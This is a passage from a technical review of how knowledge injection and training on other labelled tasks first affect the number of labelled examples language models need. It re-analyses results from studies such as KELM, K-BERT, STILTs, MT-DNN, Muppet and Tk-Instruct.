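Much of the early evidence comes from BERT, which was pretrained on far less text than RoBERTa. Lu and colleagues tested KELM on both models using ReCoRD, a set of questions about news articles. KELM raised the share of exactly correct answers from 71.3% to 76.2% with the larger version of BERT, but only from 88.4% to 89.1% with the larger version of RoBERTa. It removed 17% of BERT's errors and 6% of RoBERTa's. Lu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had already learned much of what the knowledge graphs contain, noting that its pretraining data included 76 gigabytes of news.

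Tsinghua's ERNIE also lost its two-point gain on TACRED when Wang and colleagues rebuilt it on RoBERTa. On Open Entity it scored 74.9, below RoBERTa's 75.4. With one example for each medical relation, it scored 38.0% and RoBERTa scored 50.8%. Wang and colleagues note that ERNIE has no knowledge of biomedical entities.

Lu and colleagues reply that KELM is meant for specialised fields, where a developer may have a knowledge graph but little text for further pretraining. That is plausible, but their main tests used general knowledge and public benchmarks. LUKE is stronger evidence that adding knowledge in pretraining can still help a model already trained on a lot of text. It also builds on RoBERTa, and it answered 90.6% of the ReCoRD questions correctly, with 19% fewer errors than RoBERTa. However, LUKE has 128 million more weights than RoBERTa, and its pretraining took about 30 days on 16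 graphics processors.

### Right facts and random facts

Adding more facts can also do harm. Bhana and van Zyl (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning*, adapted K-BERT to English using facts from Wikidata. Their version adds a fact only if it is similar enough in meaning to the sentence. Over ten runs, it scored 85.66 on sentence similarity and 94.65% on news topics, while BERT scored 85.73 and 94.60%. Neither difference was significant. They concluded that the inserted facts introduce noise.

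When people chose the facts by hand, accuracy on news topics rose significantly, to 95.24%, but performance on sentence similarity did not improve. Bhana and van Zyl take this as evidence that a few relevant facts help on suitable tasks. It is poor evidence that adding facts reduces the work of labelling, because choosing facts for an article can take as much work as labelling it. They were also chosen to help with the task, in the test articles as well as the training articles, and adding "football club" after "Manchester United" almost reveals that the topic is sport.

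A more serious objection is that the models may not use the facts at all. In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five knowledge-enhanced models again, replacing the matching facts with random ones, so that "Bob Dylan" might come with the entry for a Norwegian river. They also tried random numbers in place of the facts. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five seeds. The scores without added knowledge are BERT's, from earlier papers.

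| Model and task | No added knowledge | Matching facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's ERNIE, type of an entity | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| K-BERT, medical names | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| LUKE, finding answers in a passage | – | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.3 |

Random facts did about as well as matching ones on most of the 12 datasets. Fu and colleagues suggest that the added facts act as noise, which can still improve results by making the models less likely to overfit the training examples. If so, some of the published gains credited to knowledge come from this effect instead.

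The test applies only to fine-tuning. Tsinghua's ERNIE had already been pretrained with correct links, and Fu and colleagues accept that adding knowledge during pretraining has had some success. KEPLER receives no facts during fine-tuning, so the objection does not affect its results.

Fu and colleagues also found a case where it mattered whether the facts were correct. They replaced detailed facts with a short description of each entity's type. For example, "Blowin' in the Wind" would be described as a song. On FewRel, BERT scored 87.3 with correct descriptions, 83.4 with random ones and 84.9 with none. On Open Entity, correct descriptions scored only 0.4 points higher than random ones, which is within the variation between runs. The descriptions helped most when the task was to name the relation between two entities, where each entity's type is a strong clue.

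Developers can give a large model facts without further pretraining. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) distinguishes fine-tuning a model on new knowledge from retrieval, which looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt. Like K-BERT, retrieval supplies facts as text. Fu and colleagues tried something similar with ChatGPT in 2023, on a sample of TACRED. Accuracy was 88% without added facts, 88% with all the Wikidata facts about each entity, and 92% with the short descriptions. The choice of facts mattered for a large model too, at least in this small test.

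The models of 2026 were trained on far more text than RoBERTa or the ChatGPT of 2023, so adding facts about well-known people and works will probably help little. Facts that appear in no public text, such as what a company's internal product codes refer to, are more likely to replace labelled examples.

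## Training on other labelled tasks first

Between pretraining and fine-tuning, a developer can train a model on tasks that other people have already labelled. As the results for frozen encoders suggested, this can reduce the number of labels needed for closely related tasks but hurt performance on others. The labels for the earlier tasks also count towards the total used.

### One intermediate task

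Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, fine-tuned the larger BERT on one large labelled dataset, replaced its output layer with a new random one, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. They tried four intermediate tasks: inference on MNLI, inference on SNLI (which has the same three classes), matching questions, and spotting fake sentences that a program made by swapping words in real ones. The table shows some of the best and worst combinations.

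| Target task | Intermediate task | 1,000 target examples: without / with | All target examples: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (RTE) | MNLI | 69.0 / 82.7 | 70.0 / 83.4 |
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | SNLI | 69.7 / 78.6 | 86.2 / 86.1 |
| Grammatical judgement (CoLA) | MNLI | 54.0 / 44.0 | 62.1 / 59.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Fake sentences | 91.1 / 72.5 | 92.5 / 92.1 |

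After training on SNLI, BERT scored higher with 1,000 MNLI examples than it did with 5,000 without SNLI training (77.1), so it needed less than a fifth as many MNLI examples to reach the same score. The benefit disappeared with all 393,000 MNLI examples. It remained with the full RTE training set, but that set has only 2,500 examples. RTE scores are also noisy. Without SNLI training, BERT's best score from 20 runs on the same RTE examples was 70.0 in one experiment and 74.0 in another, but a difference of four points can't explain a gain of 13.

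Phang and colleagues conclude that training on an intermediate task first helps most when labels are scarce. Their results support this if the developer picks the best intermediate task for each target, with an average gain of 3.1 points with 1,000 examples and 1.8 with all of them. The researchers picked those tasks using the same examples they reported scores on. When MNLI was the intermediate task for every target, the average gain was only 0.9 points with 1,000 examples and 1.6 with all of them, largely because of the loss on grammatical judgement.

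### One encoder for nine tasks

Training on several tasks at once avoids having to choose one. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, trained BERT on all nine GLUE tasks together, with about 954,000 labelled examples. The tasks shared the encoder, but each had its own output layer. Each update used a batch from one task, and the batches came in random order.

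They then fine-tuned the result, MT-DNN, on two inference datasets that were not used in its earlier training. SNLI has three classes. SciTail has two, which mark whether a sentence from the web supports a statement based on a science question. The table gives accuracies for models built on the smaller BERT, averaged over five samples. The last column is interpolated on a logarithmic axis.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | BERT | MT-DNN | Examples BERT needs to match MT-DNN |
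|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 549 (0.1%) | 52.5 | 82.1 | about 16,000 |
| SNLI | 5,493 (1%) | 78.1 | 85.2 | about 37,000 |
| SNLI | 54,936 (10%) | 86.7 | 88.4 | about 136,000 |
| SNLI | 549,367 (all) | 91.0 | 91.5 | not reached |
| SciTail | 23 (0.1%) | 51.2 | 81.9 | about 230 |
| SciTail | 235 (1%) | 82.2 | 88.3 | about 1,300 |
| SciTail | 2,359 (10%) | 90.5 | 91.1 | about 3,400 |
| SciTail | 23,596 (all) | 94.3 | 95.7 | not reached |

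On SNLI, MT-DNN's data advantage fell from about 29 to 7 and then 2.5, while its lead counted in examples grew from about 15,000 to 80,000. This is how a head start behaves in the rectified law. (The paper's text says that MT-DNN reached 82.1% on SNLI with 23 examples, but 23 is the figure for SciTail.)

The head start probably comes more from one dataset, MNLI, than from the variety of tasks. MNLI supplied 393,000 of the earlier labels and uses the same three-way classification as SNLI. Liu and colleagues did not test a version without it.

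BERT's lowest scores may also reflect too little training. The paper's general settings allow at most five passes over the data in batches of 32, so 23 examples give at most five updates. MT-DNN could hardly have trained a new output layer in five updates either, so it may have reused one from an earlier inference task.

### Dozens of datasets

Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues (2021) called this stage pre-finetuning in *Muppet* and extended it to 46 datasets with 4.8 million labelled examples. They trained RoBERTa and BART on classification, summarisation, reading comprehension and common-sense questions.

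With so many tasks, those with large losses can dominate training. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore divided each loss by the logarithm of the number of possible answers, $n$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\log n}.$$

A model that guesses between two classes has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.69$, and one that guesses among 50,000 tokens has a loss of $\log 50{,}000 = 10.8$. Dividing each loss by the logarithm of the number of options makes both equal to 1. Each update also combined examples from many tasks, which worked much better than training on one dataset after another.

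The smaller RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 87.8% on RTE but only from 87.6% to 88.1% on MNLI, which has far more labelled examples. BART's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 75.9% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test whose training examples were part of the mixture.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also varied the number of datasets, starting from 10. On four of the five test tasks, pre-finetuning on too few datasets made RoBERTa worse than no pre-finetuning. The turning point was usually around 15 datasets, after which accuracy kept rising as they added more. The fifth task, RTE, improved from the start. Every mixture included all five test tasks, so a model could do worse on MNLI even after extra training on MNLI's labels.

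Fifteen is not a general minimum, since MT-DNN improved on BERT with nine tasks. The two studies used different starting models and training methods.

Aghajanyan and colleagues tested smaller training sets by fine-tuning on 10% to 100% of two datasets that they had left out of the mixtures. Models pre-finetuned on 34 or 40 datasets reached high accuracy with much less data than plain RoBERTa needed. But 10% of the larger dataset, QNLI, is still over 10,000 examples. QNLI is also a reworked version of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset that was in every mixture, so the task was not entirely new to the pre-finetuned models.

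### From output layers to instructions

MT-DNN and Muppet need a separate output layer for most classification tasks. Instruction tuning avoids this, because the model writes its answer as text. For *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks with written definitions and trained versions of T5 on 757 of them. The resulting model, Tk-Instruct, takes as input a task's definition, two worked examples and the case to solve.

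Tk-Instruct's score on unseen tasks rose steadily with each doubling of the number of training tasks, but using more than 64 examples per task did not improve it. With 64 examples each, 757 tasks require about 48,000 labelled examples.

Instruction tuning also gives later fine-tuning a better starting point. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) compared T5 with Flan-T5, a version trained on 1,836 tasks with instructions, by fine-tuning each on single target tasks. On five tasks left out of its instruction tuning, Flan-T5 learned in fewer updates and reached higher accuracy, though this does not show that it needed fewer labels. But on some targets with little data, Flan-T5 did better without fine-tuning on the target than T5 did with it.

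### Tk-Instruct against T5-3B

Gupta, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Tuned Models are Quick Learners*, measured how training on other labelled tasks first changes the number of labelled examples a model needs. They compared the 3-billion-weight Tk-Instruct with T5-3B on 119 tasks that Tk-Instruct had not seen. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task in one setting, and one copy on all the tasks together in the other. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the model's answer shares, in order, with the reference answer. For one-word answers, it is close to accuracy.

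| Most labels per task | All target labels | T5-3B, separate | Tk-Instruct, separate | T5-3B, together | Tk-Instruct, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,600 (3%) | – | 65.93 | – | 66.78 |
| 200 | 22,200 (6%) | – | 68.34 | – | 70.40 |
| 1,000 | 95,000 (25%) | 68.91 | 71.71 | 68.10 | 73.14 |
| No limit | 374,700 (100%) | 70.99 | 72.04 | – | 74.68 |

Gupta and colleagues' main claim is that Tk-Instruct matches the best supervised results with 6% of the data. They compare a Tk-Instruct trained on all tasks together, which scored 70.40, with T5-3B models trained on one task each, which scored 70.99. When Tk-Instruct was also trained on each task separately, it scored 68.34 with 6% of the data and needed somewhere between 6% and 25% to match T5-3B trained on all of it. They did not train T5-3B on all the tasks together with all the data. The score of 74.68 is also doubtful, because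 the paper's averages by category imply about 71.9.

The two models' inputs also differed. Tk-Instruct received the definition and two worked examples with every case, while T5-3B received only the case. To measure the effect of the instructions, Gupta and colleagues trained another T5-3B on the same 757 earlier tasks and then fine-tuned it on up to 200 labels per target task, both times without instructions. It scored 64.29 on separate tasks (65.3 by the category averages) and 65.63 on all tasks together. The instructions therefore added three to five points.

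The overall averages don't show what the earlier tasks were worth without instructions, because no plain T5-3B was trained on 200 labels per task. But 16 of the 119 tasks have fewer than 200 labels in total, so on those tasks all the models had the same labels. Averaging the paper's scores for individual tasks in the separate setting gives the following:

| Target tasks | T5-3B | T5-3B after earlier tasks, no instructions | Tk-Instruct |
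|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tasks with 17 to 191 labels | 45.6 | 53.5 | 68.7 |
| Other 103 tasks, up to 200 labels each | – | 66–67 | 68.3 |
| Other 103 tasks, up to 1,000 labels each | 72.5 | – | 72.2 |
| Other 103 tasks, all labels | 74.9 | – | 72–73 |

On the 16 small tasks, training on the earlier tasks alone added 8 points, and the instructions added another 15. With up to 1,000 labels per task, Tk-Instruct's whole lead over T5-3B came from these 16 tasks. On the other 103, the two models were level, and T5-3B was ahead when all the labels were used.

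One word-analogy task with 94 labels had a surprisingly large effect on the results. T5-3B scored 2 on it, or 80 after training on the earlier tasks, and Tk-Instruct scored 98. Without this task, Tk-Instruct trained on 25% of the data would only have tied with T5-3B trained on all of it.

T5-3B may also have had too little training on the small tasks, since each run made only two passes through the data. The scores come from single runs. On one task, Tk-Instruct scored 48 in one run and 69 in another with the same 83 labels.

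When the models trained on all tasks together, Tk-Instruct led by five points at 25% of the data, but T5-3B was at a particular disadvantage because it had no instructions. Four of the tasks come from MNLI and involve different questions about similar inputs. T5-3B averaged 92 on these four when it trained on each separately, but 46 when it trained on all tasks together, probably because it couldn't distinguish the four tasks without instructions. Tk-Instruct averaged 86 on them in the joint setting.

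### Which tasks suffered

According to the paper's abstract, instruction tuning hurts performance on question rewriting and title generation. For the joint setting, the evidence is a table whose column headings are out of order. In the appendix's results with up to 1,000 labels per task, Tk-Instruct scored 67.6 on question rewriting and T5-3B scored 67.9. On title generation, Tk-Instruct scored slightly higher, 43.9 to 42.2.

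In the separate setting, some of the losses are real:

| Category | T5-3B, up to 1,000 labels | Tk-Instruct, up to 1,000 | T5-3B, all | Tk-Instruct, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the question be answered? | 78.8 | 75.2 | 80.4 | 74.4 |
| Title generation | 46.8 | 43.0 | 48.4 | 44.6 |
| Question rewriting | 71.0 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| What a word refers to | 68.6 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 82.8 |
| Turning data into text | 50.9 | 57.8 | 52.8 | 59.1 |

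Nearly half of the loss on titles comes from one task, on which Tk-Instruct scored close to zero. The loss on judging whether a question can be answered grew with more labels, which suggests a lower maximum score.

### What T5-3B had already seen

T5-3B may already have been trained on labelled tasks before fine-tuning. *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the original T5 was trained on a mix of supervised and unsupervised tasks. A later release, T5 v1.1, was trained only on unlabelled web text. T5-LM is a version of T5 trained further to predict the next word.

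Wang and colleagues started the 11-billion-weight Tk-Instruct from T5 v1.1, but they do not clearly name the release behind the smaller versions. Other papers disagree about the starting point of the Tk-Instruct models in general. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) gives T5 v1.1, while Longpre and colleagues give T5-LM. *Improving Cross-Task Generalization with Step-by-Step Instructions* (2023) also treats the models as versions of T5-LM.

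Gupta and colleagues call their baseline just "T5-3B", the usual name for the 3B model in the original T5 release. If they used that model, it had already been trained on labelled tasks such as RTE, one of the 119 target tasks. The comparison would then understate how much training on other labelled tasks first helps.

### Why earlier tasks help at first and can hurt later

Training on earlier tasks can teach a model what form its answers should take. T5's original pretraining consists largely of filling gaps in text, which doesn't train it to reply with a single label. The word-analogy task shows how much learning the answer format can matter. Aghajanyan and colleagues found something similar for encoders. On small datasets, keeping the output layer from pre-finetuning generally worked better than starting with a new one.

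A related task can also teach the model the distinctions it will need. Phang and colleagues discarded the output layer after the intermediate task, so BERT's gain on RTE must have come from changes inside the encoder. Training on MNLI had already taught the encoder to represent whether one sentence follows from another, and fine-tuning on RTE only had to connect that information to a new output layer. Extra training alone does not have this effect. The fake-sentence task had 600,000 examples, yet training on it first lowered BERT's accuracy after fine-tuning on 1,000 MNLI examples from 69.7% to 35.3%, close to guessing.

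The same process can weaken information that the earlier task doesn't need. A model can often judge whether one sentence follows from another without detecting grammatical mistakes, which may be why training on MNLI hurt grammatical judgement. More target labels can repair some of the damage, since the drop shrank from 10 points with 1,000 examples to 2.3 with all 8,500. BERT first tuned on part-of-speech tagging led with one example per class but not with ten. It could not recover in this way because its weights were frozen.

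Training first on a task that seems similar to the target task can still lower a model's score. Phang and colleagues designed the fake-sentence task, which involves spotting swapped words, with grammatical judgement in mind. With all the data, it raised the grammatical judgement score of ELMo, an older and weaker encoder, from 15.6 to 27.3, but lowered BERT's from 62.1 to 52.4. This exercise may have been too crude for BERT, which had already learned more grammar than the task required.

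Tasks also compete for a model's limited capacity. Longpre and colleagues found that accuracy on the tasks used in instruction tuning peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined. In larger models the peak came later and the decline was smaller. On unseen tasks, all but the smallest model kept improving as more tasks were added, up to the full collection.

### Newer models

In some specialised fields, instruction tuning on other tasks does not replace labelled examples of the target task. In *LLMs that Understand Processes* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.562 at detecting anomalies in business processes after instruction tuning on other tasks from the same field. An 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on anomaly detection scored 0.88, and a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.85. Both fine-tuned models had large amounts of labelled data, so the result doesn't show how few labels would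 have been enough.

*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) did vary the number of labels, comparing a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini with models based on BERT. Most models were more than 68% accurate on the easier of its two tasks with 20% of the training data, but none reached 50% on the harder task with 80%. However, GPT-4o-mini differs from BERT in much more than instruction tuning. A clean test of instruction tuning would fine-tune the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model on the same labels, with the same instructions in the input. The 30-task curves described earlier all start from an instruction-tuned model, so they provide only half of this comparison.

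### Labels saved or labels moved

Tk-Instruct was first trained on 100 labels for each of 757 tasks, or 75,700 in all. It then scored 68.34 with 22,200 target labels, which brings its total to 97,900. T5-3B scored 68.91 with 95,000 target labels and, unless it was the original release, no earlier ones. Across these 119 tasks, instruction tuning therefore replaced most of the target labels with labels from other tasks and saved none overall.

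The earlier labels can be reused, however. Tk-Instruct needed about 610 fewer labels per target task than T5-3B for nearly the same score, so the total reduction would equal the 75,700 earlier labels after about 124 target tasks. If 64 labels per earlier task are enough, as Wang and colleagues found, that number falls to about 80. These estimates are averages over very different tasks, and some of the reduction attributed here to the earlier tasks may have come from the instructions.

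The trade-off is less favourable for MT-DNN. With 549 SNLI labels, it matched a BERT model trained on about 16,000, but its earlier training had used 954,000 labels. It would take about 60 tasks with the same reduction to offset that number.

A developer who downloads a finished model doesn't pay for the earlier labels, so needing fewer target labels is a real saving for that developer. It can also make sense to pay for earlier labels if they are much cheaper than the target labels, for example if crowd workers can label the earlier task but only doctors can label the target. But the two tasks would have to be closely related, and the results for grammatical judgement show that this can be hard to tell in advance.
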